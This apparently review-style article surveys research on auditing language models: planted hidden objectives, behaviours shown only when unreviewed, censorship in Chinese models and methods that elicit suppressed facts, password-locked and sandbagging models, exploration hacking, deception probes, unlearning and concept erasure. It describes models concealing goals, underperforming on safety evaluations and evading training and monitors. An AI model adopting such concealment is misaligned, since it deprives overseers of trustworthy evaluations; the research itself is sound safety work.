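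Most of these behaviours are single habits. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set investigators the harder task of finding one motive behind many habits.

Developers often train assistants with a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Marks and colleagues gave their model fictional documents about a University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. To win, an investigator must discover that the model's odd habits exploit flaws in reward models and that the model has learned this.

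Three of the four human teams that tried to uncover a planted secret succeeded. When Anthropic later gave the task to AI agents, a single agent succeeded 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%, partly because single agents tended to get stuck on their first idea. Anthropic had used this task while developing the agents, so they may do worse on other models.

Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to these successes. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the fictional documents and failed with one trained without them. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as another way to search the training data. Such a search would help little if the harmful data were very rare, or if no particular data caused the behaviour.

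They repeated the audit in 2026 on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the same hidden objective. This time they trained both a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences, only on general text. Anthropic reports that agents with the natural language autoencoder and no access to the model's training data uncovered the objective 12 to 15% of the time. Agents without the natural language autoencoder uncovered it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

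In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read descriptions of the model's activations. Some of these descriptions referred to the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. The natural language autoencoder had never been trained on the fictional study, but it started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained knowledge of the study. The test is still fair in this respect, because an auditor with full access to a real model could make such a copy too.

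The choice of layer is a more serious problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier work on the same objective had found a feature for reward-model bias. Someone investigating an unknown objective would not have earlier work to guide them. Descriptions from two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not the motive behind them. The method also did little to help agents find more of the individual habits, so its main benefit was connecting them.

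Access to more data could make agents less successful. Agents that could search only the pre-training text often found the fictional study almost immediately. Those that could also search the post-training data succeeded less often, because they expected the cause to be in that data and mostly looked there.

### Do planted secrets resemble natural ones?

Narrow training can make a planted secret too easy to find, but a tool may also miss a secret because careless training has damaged the model. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) compared 19 small models with harmless planted habits. The logit lens found the habits more easily in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Wang and colleagues also retrained 80 models from another collection using a gentler method, and the logit lens results tended to improve most for the models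 that regained the most general ability.

Wang and colleagues suggest reducing the damage by averaging the weights of the trained model with those of the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

Here q lies between 0 and 1. A lower value preserves more of the original model's abilities but weakens the planted behaviour. Researchers can choose a value that keeps the behaviour without making the model obviously abnormal.

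A hidden behaviour may also appear only in circumstances the investigator does not think to test. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. One, for example, stopped warning users about clear dangers. The researchers tried five prefill methods and five that cast the model as a character other than an assistant. None of the ten distinguished these models from versions without the hidden behaviour. The high success rates of prefills on the encoded instruction and the user's gender are therefore weak evidence that prefills would uncover behaviour of this kind.

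Kane and colleagues found another way to tell them apart. They trained each model on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour but updated only a small, random share of its adjustable parameters. Their measure is

recovered behaviour = score after training a share of the parameters ÷ score after training all of them

The idea is that a model that already has a behaviour needs less training to show it openly. With 5% of the parameters updated, four of the five models learned their own hidden behaviour almost as fully as with complete training, but not the other models' behaviours. The exception was a model trained to leave tasks unfinished. The method also distinguished seven smaller *AuditBench* models from the model they were based on, though Kane and colleagues had selected models that displayed their behaviour clearly.

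They then tried it on behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search through many prompts had found some that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it had not, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters, recovered behaviour was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two.

This is encouraging, but developers also train models not to insult users or recommend drugs, so those behaviours might be harder to teach anyway. A comparison using Gemma 3 27B is less open to this objection. Gemma tends to express distress in long conversations, and training 5% of its parameters brought out this behaviour almost fully. Teaching it to answer in Greek or to keep mentioning birds, which developers have little reason to discourage, required training at least 25% of them. The investigator still has to suspect a particular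 behaviour and collect examples of it, and Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

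## What do the tools uncover in models trained to censor?

When researchers plant a secret in a model, they decide what their tools have to find. State-aligned censorship in Chinese language models avoids this problem because developers added it for reasons unrelated to testing these tools. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites Chinese rules from 2023 that require AI providers to restrict content threatening state power, national unity or social stability. Outsiders can also check the models' answers, since events such as the Tiananmen Square protests are well documented outside China. But without the developers' training data, they cannot be sure which omissions are deliberate.

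### Ninety questions and 1,500 facts

Casademunt and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 topics, including Falun Gong, Tibet, Taiwan and the Great Leap Forward. Qwen3-32B answered every question five times, and another model scored the answers for accuracy. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest scores and used 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test.

The reference facts come from GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model that answers such questions freely. It answered each question 20 times. Other models split the answers into single claims, merged duplicates and checked each claim, and the researchers dropped any claim that appeared fewer than three times. This left more than 1,500 facts. For the question of why the writer Liu Xiaobo was detained in 2008, the facts include that he helped draft Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic freedoms in China.

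The researchers tested Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, sampling ten answers per question for each method. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored each answer's honesty from 0 (false or evasive) to 100 (correct and complete). It also marked each reference fact as mentioned, absent or contradicted. In the table, an answer contains a falsehood if it contradicts at least one reference fact.

| Method | 32B: honesty score | 32B: answers with a falsehood | 8B: honesty score | 8B: answers with a falsehood |
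|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 36.6% | 17.2 | 45.4% |
| Instruction to be truthful | 52.3 | 35.2% | 19.8 | 36.2% |
| 16 example answers in the prompt | 66.1 | 20.7% | 25.8 | 48.4% |
| Prefilled reply | 53.4 | 29.0% | 23.1 | 48.3% |
| Prefilled user turn | 37.9 | 40.6% | 15.5 | 14.9% |
| Raw text continuation | 62.9 | 16.9% | 34.8 | 29.4% |
| Honesty training | 52.0 | 32.9% | 40.2 | 37.0% |
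| Steering towards truthfulness | 59.5 | 24.8% | 25.9 | 46.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, as an upper bound | 94.0 | 3.9% | 94.0 | 3.9% |

The example answers were the model's own truthful replies to unrelated questions. In raw text continuation, the usual chat format is removed and the model continues a document that stops where an unbiased AI is about to answer. Honesty training used conversations on other subjects in which the assistant is honest despite instructions to deceive, or admits to an earlier deception.

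Example answers gave the highest honesty score for the 32B model, while honesty training was best for the 8B model. When the researchers pooled all ten answers to each question, honesty training raised the share of facts that the 8B model got right from 26% to 73%. Raw text continuation came second on both models and needs no access to the weights.

No method removed all the falsehoods. The 8B model's low rate of falsehoods with a prefilled user turn is misleading, because those answers were very short and mentioned only 8.6% of the facts. Prefilling the user turn had worked well on two of the three planted secrets, but it did not work well on this test.

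Some of the methods may work by disrupting the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty, since filling the prompt with random chat or training on an ordinary instruction dataset also made answers notably more honest. The two best black-box methods also worked on much larger models. For DeepSeek-R1, raw text continuation raised the honesty score from 15.3 to 82.6, and example answers raised it to 76.9. For Qwen3.5-397B, the score rose from 27.1 to 75.6 with raw text continuation and to 50.5 with example answers.

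White-box tools had no clear advantage. Steering helped on the 32B model but much less on the 8B model. The researchers also tried a sparse autoencoder, but most of its features only reflected words already in the text.

### Ending refusals does not end falsehoods

Casademunt and colleagues also tested published versions of both models with the refusal direction removed. Refusals fell below 1%, but falsehoods from the 8B model did not decrease. A model that no longer refuses can still answer with the official account.

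The choice of questions made removing the refusal direction look less useful than it might have otherwise. During question selection, a refusal scored 50 and a false answer scored close to 0, so the questions that Qwen3-32B answered falsely scored lowest. The model refused only 6.4% of the time on the final test, which left little for this method to improve. The researchers say they could have chosen questions the model always refuses, and they expect this method would then have done best.

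Counting refusals can also miss censorship. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) asked several Qwen models 16 politically sensitive questions in Chinese. Qwen3-8B refused four of them, while two newer Qwen3.5 models refused none. But a judge model gave the newer models' answers an average of 5 out of 5 for agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives. An audit that counted only refusals would have recorded an improvement. The sample is small, however, and the scores come from a single judge.

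Frank then tried to remove a direction for politically sensitive topics. In three models, accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 out of 32, and evasive ones fell from six to four. Frank describes this as removing the censorship, but a change of two answers is weak evidence for that. In Qwen3-8B, 39% of answers described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and only 1% were accurate. Frank takes this to mean that the direction also carries factual knowledge. Another possible cause is the strength of the intervention, which was 2 to 20 times what is needed to remove the direction. At 8 times, the activation's component along the direction is reversed and becomes seven times as large.

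### Can a model recognise its own false answers?

Casademunt and colleagues next tested whether false answers could be detected without changing how the model answers. They left out ambiguous answers and measured

balanced accuracy = (share of false answers flagged + share of truthful answers passed) ÷ 2

Guessing gives 50%. Qwen3-32B flagged 80.9% of its false answers and passed 91.7% of its truthful ones, which gives 86.3%.

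| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini judges the answer | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The model judges its own answer, presented as another model's | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| Researchers ask the model if its last answer was inaccurate | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Linear probe | 71.3% | 82.7% |

The results depended heavily on how the question was worded. The 8B model could judge an answer presented as another model's, but when asked about its own last answer, it reported errors more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

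The researchers trained the probe on pairs of identical statements, one preceded by an instruction to be accurate and the other by an instruction to give false information. None of the statements concerned China. Running the probe takes much less compute than asking the model, but on the 32B model it wrongly flagged 43% of truthful answers. On the ten tuning questions, both models' probes had an AUC of only about 0.55, so their performance may depend heavily on the questions. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report in *Telling FIBS* that newer probes, trained on a much larger dataset, also detect false answers on politically sensitive topics.

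A probe that recognises a sensitive topic is less informative. Frank's probes perfectly separated sensitive prompts from matched controls in all nine models, but there were only 48 prompts and thousands of dimensions. In Qwen3-8B, a probe could fit randomly shuffled labels just as well. On topics left out of training, the probes still scored 94 to 100%, including 99% for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. A model can therefore recognise a sensitive subject without being trained to follow the Chinese government's line on it.

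### DeepSeek's reasoning and its answers

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for sensitive content that DeepSeek-R1 includes in its reasoning but omits from its answers, using DeepSeek's own online service. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles censored in China, and asked the model in Chinese to comment on each. They also asked about 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal. For each reply they calculated

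relevance = topic words in the answer ÷ topic words in the reasoning × 100

Twelve of the 646 topics produced an error message or a blank reply. For another 72 (11.1%), relevance was 0, meaning that the reasoning contained words from the topic but the answer contained none. Neither result occurred with the 20 comparison topics, but that group is small. If each comparison topic also had an 11% chance of a relevance of 0, there would still be about a one in ten chance of seeing no such case among the 20.

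Qiu and colleagues estimated what R1's answers left out by giving R1's reasoning to its base model, DeepSeek-V3, and comparing the two models' answers. R1's answers tended to use fewer words about transparency, government accountability and civic mobilisation. The comparison may understate the omissions, because V3 could be censored too.

Smaller models trained on R1's output often skip their reasoning on politically sensitive prompts. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) gave three of these models 1,455 prompts that the Chinese Communist Party would probably find objectionable. The models skipped their reasoning on 60 to 75% of these prompts, compared with about 5% or less of harmful and harmless prompts. They openly refused only 25 to 44% of the sensitive prompts, and many of their other answers without reasoning followed the government's position.

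Cyberey and Evans found a direction for "thought suppression" by weighting the average activations with a score for each prompt. The score was the probability that the model would end its reasoning at once minus the probability that it would begin reasoning. Steering against the direction made one model reason again, and it then explained why Tiananmen is a taboo subject in China. The evidence that this also uncensors the answers is limited to a few examples.

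Skipping the reasoning seems to be more a sign of censorship than its cause. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found that a 70-billion-parameter model of the same kind gave no reasoning in 96% of its refusals. When they forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless requests, it refused only three.

### Mapping topics without a list

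All these tests start from topics that researchers already expect to be sensitive. Rager and colleagues designed a crawler to find refused topics without such a list. It starts from the phrase "a sensitive topic" and repeats three steps:

- It prefills the model's reply, or its reasoning, with the start of a list of forbidden topics, and the model continues the list.
- It removes topics that it has already found.
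- It has the model write six requests about each new topic and then answer them. If the model fails to write or answer at least half, the topic counts as refused and becomes a starting point for another round.

The researchers first tried the crawler on Tulu 3 8B, whose public training data covers 36 kinds of request it should refuse. The crawler found 30 of them, while asking the model directly found 28 with fewer prompts. The crawler was more useful on the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where it found refusals about Taiwan, human rights and protests that direct questions had missed.

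It also found that a version of this model, which the company Perplexity had retrained to remove the censorship, refused questions about Tiananmen when compressed to 8 bits per weight. The full-precision version answered them. Perplexity had evaluated the full-precision version but was running the compressed one in its public service. It fixed the problem by April 2025. An audit therefore has to test the version that people use.

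The crawler cannot show whether a developer intended a refusal. It also searches only for refusals, so it would miss the slanted answers that Frank found in newer Qwen models.

### Comparing the features of two models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder for two models at once. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder turns their activations into a single list of features. Each feature has one direction for rebuilding model A's activation, d_A, and another for rebuilding model B's, d_B. The lengths of these directions indicate which model a feature belongs to:

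share belonging to A = ‖d_A‖ ÷ (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

With lengths of 3 and 1, the share is 0.75. A value near 0.5 means the models share the feature, and a value near 1 means it belongs almost entirely to A.

Training favours shared features because they help to rebuild both activations. To counter this, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved some features for each model:

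rebuilt A = shared features + features reserved for A

rebuilt B = shared features + features reserved for B

This crosscoder was trained on 100 million pairs of activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The features reserved for Qwen included one for alignment with Chinese Communist Party positions and narrower ones for Taiwan and Hong Kong. Those reserved for Llama included one for American exceptionalism.

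The researchers then steered each model with its feature on 30 prompts, and Claude Opus 4.1 rated the answers for ideology and coherence. Turning up the party-alignment feature made Qwen's answers agree more with the party's narratives, and turning it down made them agree less, while both stayed coherent. It had almost no effect in Llama. Qwen normally refused to answer when asked about Tiananmen, but it produced propaganda with the feature turned up and a more truthful answer with it turned down. The ratings did not measure factual accuracy, so they do not show that steering generally makes Qwen more truthful.

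The party-alignment feature appeared every time the researchers retrained the crosscoder, and the American one appeared in four of five runs. They also found a party-alignment feature in a DeepSeek model, but that model is built on Qwen3 8B, so the finding is not independent confirmation. Earlier work had led them to expect ideological features, and most of the reserved features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method as a first screening step and make no claim about whether these features come from deliberate training or from the models' data.

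### The same request about another country

Liu and colleagues compared political refusals in ten models. They wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government between versions. The four Chinese-developed models refused 86.1% of requests about China, 24.0% of the same requests about a foreign democracy and 28.5% about a fictional place. For example, Kimi helped organise a petition in a Canadian city but not in Chinese cities.

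The four US-developed models also refused 22.9% of requests about China, compared with 0% of those about a foreign democracy. One possible reason is that organising a petition is riskier for the user in China. The experiment does not test this, or whether regulation causes the Chinese models' refusals.

A broader comparison found no clear national difference. The gap between Chinese and US models was 18.4 percentage points larger for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests. But when the researchers reassigned the country labels in every possible way, 24% of the assignments gave a difference at least this large. The difference also disappeared when they left out two of the US models.

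The language of a request also affects how often the models deflect. Liu and colleagues found that 23% of the Chinese-developed models' answers to political requests in Chinese were deflections, such as a suggestion to use official channels, compared with 2% in English.

### Whose facts are they?

In the test by Casademunt and colleagues, the reference facts come from GPT-4.1 mini, an American model, and another American model checked them and scored the answers. A slant shared by both could therefore affect every stage. This is a minor concern for claims with a public record, such as who drafted Charter 08. It matters more for interpretations, such as the claim that the lack of a transparent investigation into a police operation in Hong Kong deepened public suspicion. The fact count also gives a model no credit for true information that GPT-4.1 mini did not mention, so GPT-4.1 mini's own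 score is probably a little too high. Comparisons between methods on the same model are safer because every method is scored against the same facts.

The correct facts must already have been in the models, because none of the methods used data about the censored topics. Qwen3-32B also flagged most of its own false answers, which would be surprising if it had learned only the official account. Both points count against the objection that the models learned the official account as true and are not suppressing anything.

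But a model can learn both accounts from its training text and produce whichever one fits the prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest a test: a model believes a statement if it reliably makes that statement when there is no pressure to deny it. By this standard, raw text continuation is weak evidence, because the document presents a censored Chinese AI and prompts the model for the opposite account. Answers given after random chat are better evidence, because the chat does not push the model towards either account.

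The test is harder to apply to disputed political questions. As Cyberey and Evans steered one model more strongly, it went from defending the One-China principle to calling the issue complex, and finally to recognising Taiwan as an independent nation. We have no good reason to treat the last answer as the model's real view, since stronger steering may just have pushed it further in one direction.

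Some false answers also persist under every method. Even after honesty training, the 8B model contradicted 20% of the reference facts more often than it stated them correctly. It may still be suppressing those facts, or it may never have learned them.

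## How can a hidden ability be told from a missing one?

One specific, correct answer can show that a model has an ability, but more failed attempts would not settle whether Qwen3-VL-8B is suppressing the facts it still gets wrong. Each failure shows only that one attempt did not bring the fact out. A model that answers correctly once in 1,000 tries on average still has a 37% chance of failing 1,000 times in a row, and other prompts might work better.

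*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting an ability from possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers across a representative set of tasks. It possesses the ability if it does so under at least one reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not supply the ability itself. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French dictionary into the prompt is not. An ability is hidden from an auditor who knows of no prompt that brings it out. An auditor can prove that a model possesses an ability but can hardly prove that it lacks one, because nobody can try every prompt.

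Telling a hidden ability from a missing one matters when a model might deliberately do badly (sandbag) on a test of dangerous abilities, or when developers have trained a model to forget something and want to know whether it has.

### Scores below chance

Psychologists test patients for feigned impairment with multiple-choice questions. Someone who cannot answer them will score about as well as a guesser, so someone who scores far worse must be recognising the right answers and avoiding them. With 100 questions and four options each, guessing gives about 25 right answers on average, and would give 10 or fewer less than once in 1,000 tests.

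*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) looked for below-chance scores in small language models that were instructed to underperform. The models favoured certain answer positions rather than avoiding the right answers. A model that always picks option B gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, whether or not it could answer them, so this test would miss it.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced the password-locked model as a model organism for hidden abilities. It imitates a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. In the coding version, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model. The researchers could use the password to check that the ability was still there, then try to recover it without the password.

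Fine-tuning on correct solutions worked very well. For tasks with long answers, such as coding and maths, a single worked solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer carries less information. Training on one recognisable group of problems also unlocked performance on other groups, and sometimes abilities locked with a different password. Training on solutions that were often wrong led to lower performance, however many the researchers used. This could be a serious limitation if a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people writing the solutions.

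Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers, and it also recovered most of the performance in many cases. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, found models on which it fails. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task, and training makes an attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

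If one attempt out of eight succeeds and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the successful attempt has an advantage of about 2.6, and the model becomes more likely to repeat it. If all eight fail, no attempt is better than the average, so training has nothing to reinforce. A model that never shows its ability during training can therefore keep it hidden.

Jang and colleagues trained Qwen3 14B to write faulty code when a task contained a sign of a safety evaluation. The model passed about 65% of test cases without the sign and about 20% with it. Reinforcement learning restored performance in a version given a little of this training but barely improved one given more. Supervised training, in which the model imitates solutions instead of finding its own, restored both versions within about 100 steps, using only good solutions from a smaller model.

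For some tasks, nobody can reliably check the solutions. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* reports that a weaker supervisor can get sandbagging models to show their hidden ability on such tasks if developers combine supervised training with reinforcement learning. According to the abstract on the website of MATS, a research fellowship programme, neither method works reliably alone, and reinforcement learning almost always taught models to exploit the weak supervisor. The combination also depends on the model not knowing whether it is in training or deployment, because otherwise it can do well in training and sandbag afterwards.

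### An auditing game with decoys

In these experiments the researchers already knew which models were underperforming. An auditor would have to work this out without accusing honest models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two teams at the UK AI Security Institute.

The red team prepared five models. Cedar and Oak were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, Cedar on most tests and Oak only on hacking challenges. The other three were decoys that hid no ability. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched language, and Yew was Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that made it look larger but did nothing.

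The blue team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models from their transcripts, responses to different prompts and activations. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. The table shows the probability the team gave that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags broadly | 25% | 96% |
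| Oak | Sandbags on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second, so random guessing would have done better on average. The percentages probably overstate the team's confidence, because to win it had to give a sandbagging model at least 90% and an honest one at most 50%.

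Reading transcripts misled the blue team. Cedar had learned to copy a genuinely weak model, so its mistakes looked real, and the team called it the only model that should be deployed. An automated reader flagged Baobab's score of almost exactly 50% on a science test as suspicious. Trying different prompts worked no better, because even unrelated text raised some honest models' scores at least as much as Cedar's.

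Jang and colleagues had much more success with a monitor that read only their models' finished code and short justifications. It reliably distinguished the sandbagging models from smaller honest ones, probably because the sandbagging models had learned to insert bugs on purpose, whereas Cedar reproduced a real model's weaknesses. Taylor and colleagues saw a similar difference in a practice round, where a model trained to underperform when instructed sometimes made obviously deliberate errors.

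Training was the blue team's best method. The team fine-tuned models on a single correct solution from the relevant test, and Cedar's scores rose by amounts that matched how much it had been holding back. The team had no time to try this with Oak on the hacking challenges. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points, whereas the password raises it by only 13. The size of the increase from training is therefore a poor measure of how much a model was hiding.

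Training also improved honest models. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on the science test, and the blue team continued to suspect it of sandbagging. The team had hoped that training on one task would raise scores on others only in sandbagging models, but it also raised them in the honest Llama 3.1 8B. This method also failed to bring out the hidden ability of Oak, which sandbagged on one kind of task.

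Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. A developer who wants to know what a model can do could train it on correct solutions before each test, without first determining whether it is sandbagging. The developer would need correct solutions to the same kind of task. Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than a model that deliberately underperforms without having been trained to.

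### False alarms from probes and noise

The blue team also had linear probes for deception, trained in much the same way as those for the censored Qwen models. The probes gave Cedar raised scores on many tests and would have improved the team's verdicts had it relied on them. But they also responded to the double negatives in Baobab and Oak, and the team didn't trust them.

Later work suggests this caution was justified. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to fail maths problems when the prompt mentioned an external audit. A probe separated this model from the original perfectly, but it had learned to detect fine-tuning, so it also flagged at least 99% of examples from two harmless fine-tuned models.

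Soopal and colleagues then trained probes to tell sandbagging models from harmless ones that had gone through similar training. They set a standard in advance of an AUC of at least 0.9 and at most 10% false alarms on models from a new training run. The probes met this standard in one of five runs, or in two of five when the researchers used three kinds of harmless model for comparison.

*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* found a similar problem. Probes caught 89% of sandbagging when the test mixed answers from different models, but only 2% when the answers being compared came from the same model. The probes had learned to tell the models apart, and could do so even when both were honest.

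Random noise is another possible test. The idea is that concealment may be more fragile than the ability it hides, so small random changes to a model's weights could disrupt the concealment first and make scores rise. Tice and colleagues (2024, cited by Taylor and colleagues) found that this sometimes happened in sandbagging models, while honest models tended to get worse. They measured it with

improvement ratio = best accuracy at any noise level ÷ accuracy without noise

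A model whose score rises from 40% to 50% has a ratio of 1.25. When Taylor and colleagues added noise to models after the game, the ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they were not. This difference is too small and inconsistent to identify individual cases. Some of the apparent improvement may also be luck, since the formula takes the best of many noisy runs. The ratio was much higher, around 2, in models that had merely been told to underperform. Jang and colleagues also saw a temporary rise in their locked coding model's performance before stronger noise destroyed its ability.

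Asking a model whether it sandbags can produce false confessions. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B wrongly answered yes to 3 of 11 questions about sandbagging, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 6. Three other ordinary models correctly denied it every time.

A more promising black-box method is to ask the model the same question in several ways. *Same Question, Different Lies* is based on the idea that a model that lacks an ability will be confused consistently, while a model that is pretending has to choose how to fail each time and may choose differently. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, this method detected 67% of sandbagging with a 5% false alarm rate. Even so, if only 1 in 100 models were sandbagging and these rates applied to whole models, about seven in eight alarms would be false.

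### The relearning test

With unlearning, developers want the model's failures to be real. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of success. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the information is gone, the weights after unlearning should not depend on which year is correct:

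I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here θ is the model's weights, U is the unlearning method, Y is the correct answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one variable from another.

Nobody can directly calculate whether a large model's weights still contain a piece of information, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a relearning test. They choose facts that can't be inferred from one another, apply an unlearning method to all of them, retrain the model on some and test it on the rest. The retraining cannot teach the model the test facts, so if the model can answer questions about them again, the information must still have been in its weights.

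Suppose there are 100 such facts, each with a four-option question, and we retrain on 80 and test on the other 20. These are invented results:

| Model | Correct before retraining | Correct after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| After unlearning that hides the facts | 5 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| After unlearning that erases the facts | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Control that never knew the facts | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

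Before retraining, the last three models look the same. Deeb and Roger measure the difference afterwards with

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining ÷ original model's accuracy after retraining

This gives 16/18, or 89%, for the hidden facts and 5/18, or 28%, for the erased ones. The second figure is above zero because guessing gets a quarter of the answers right. The control checks that the facts are independent. If its score rose from 5 correct answers to 12, some of the other 20 facts could be inferred from the 80, and the test would be invalid.

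Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, retraining on 628 questions and testing on 157. The recovery rate for knowledge from pre-training, such as the dates of historical events, was at least 88% with every method. Much of the knowledge of historical dates returned even after they applied one method so strongly that it badly damaged the model's other abilities. As a control, they used invented birthdays that the model had never learned. Retraining on some of these raised accuracy on the others to at most 31.2%, not far above guessing.

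They also taught a model the invented birthdays and then tried to remove them with three methods, two of which had recovery rates below 35%. Facts a model learned recently through fine-tuning may therefore be easier to erase than those from pre-training, so a method that passes a test on invented facts may still fail on real ones.

A model may still contain the facts even if the recovery rate is low. If a different mechanism suppressed each fact, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others.

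### Have newer methods done better?

Progress since then has been limited. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) still describes current methods as lacking robustness, and cites evidence that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can undo the unlearning. A company fine-tuning an open model for its own use could therefore restore the unlearned knowledge by accident. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax as a hidden cause of this relearning, so checking the subject of the new training data may not be enough to prevent it.

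Good results before retraining can be misleading. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that scored 0.97 on one combined measure of unlearning quality, compared with 0.83 for the next best method, but its performance suffered after the model was retrained for a single pass on the data it was supposed to forget. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a method that resisted such retraining better than several older ones, but not as well as a model retrained without that data.

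Both studies retrained on the forgotten facts themselves, which would also teach those facts to a model that had never known them. Recovering the knowledge this way is therefore weaker evidence that it was hidden than in Deeb and Roger's test. A model retrained without the forgotten data serves as a control. If the unlearned model relearns the facts faster than the control, it has probably kept some of the knowledge. Both studies also used TOFU, a dataset of invented facts, so they may overestimate how well their methods would remove knowledge learned in pre-training.

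### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can avoid the problem by never training a model on the material. *Deep Ignorance*, which trained models on text without material about biological hazards, concludes that filtering out such material builds safeguards that resist tampering. A filtered model is much like the control in the relearning test. Retraining it on a few facts cannot recover others, because it never learned them, so someone who wants the model to have the knowledge must supply all of it.

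Filtering requires developers to choose what to exclude before pre-training, and if they change their minds they must start again. In 2024, Deeb and Roger considered this impractical because the datasets are so large. A filter can also miss relevant documents, and it cannot stop a model from using information in the prompt.

### Removing concepts from image generators

The same question arises for diffusion models, which generate images from text prompts. The model starts with random noise, predicts which part of it to remove, and repeats this until an image appears. The prompt guides each prediction. Concept erasure changes the model so that a prompt naming a concept, such as an artist's style, no longer produces it.

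*AEGIS* (2026) measures how strongly a concept has been erased by comparing the noise that the original and edited models predict. A large difference shows that the edit changed the response to a prompt, but the model may still be able to draw the concept when prompted differently.

Standard tests have the same weakness. To evaluate a method that removes object classes, *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) generated 200 images with the prompt "a photo of the" followed by the class name, then checked for the object with an image classifier. This resembles asking a language model one direct question many times.

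*M-ErasureBench* (2025) tested other ways to elicit the erased concept. With ordinary prompts, the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the requested object in 96% of images. Three erasure methods reduced this rate to 26%, 18% and 15% on average, though cars still appeared in 44 to 59% of images when requested. Prompts designed to get around the erasure raised the average for the first method, ESD, from 26% to 67%.

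The researchers also replaced the object's name with a learned embedding, a vector optimised to make the model draw the object. With access to the model's internals, they brought the rate above 50% for many objects with every method. This result is harder to interpret because the vector might supply some of the missing concept, much as a dictionary in the prompt supplies a translation. Trying the same thing on a model never trained on the object would show how much the vector contributes. Inspecting the edited model may also help, and *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) does this with sparse autoencoder probes.

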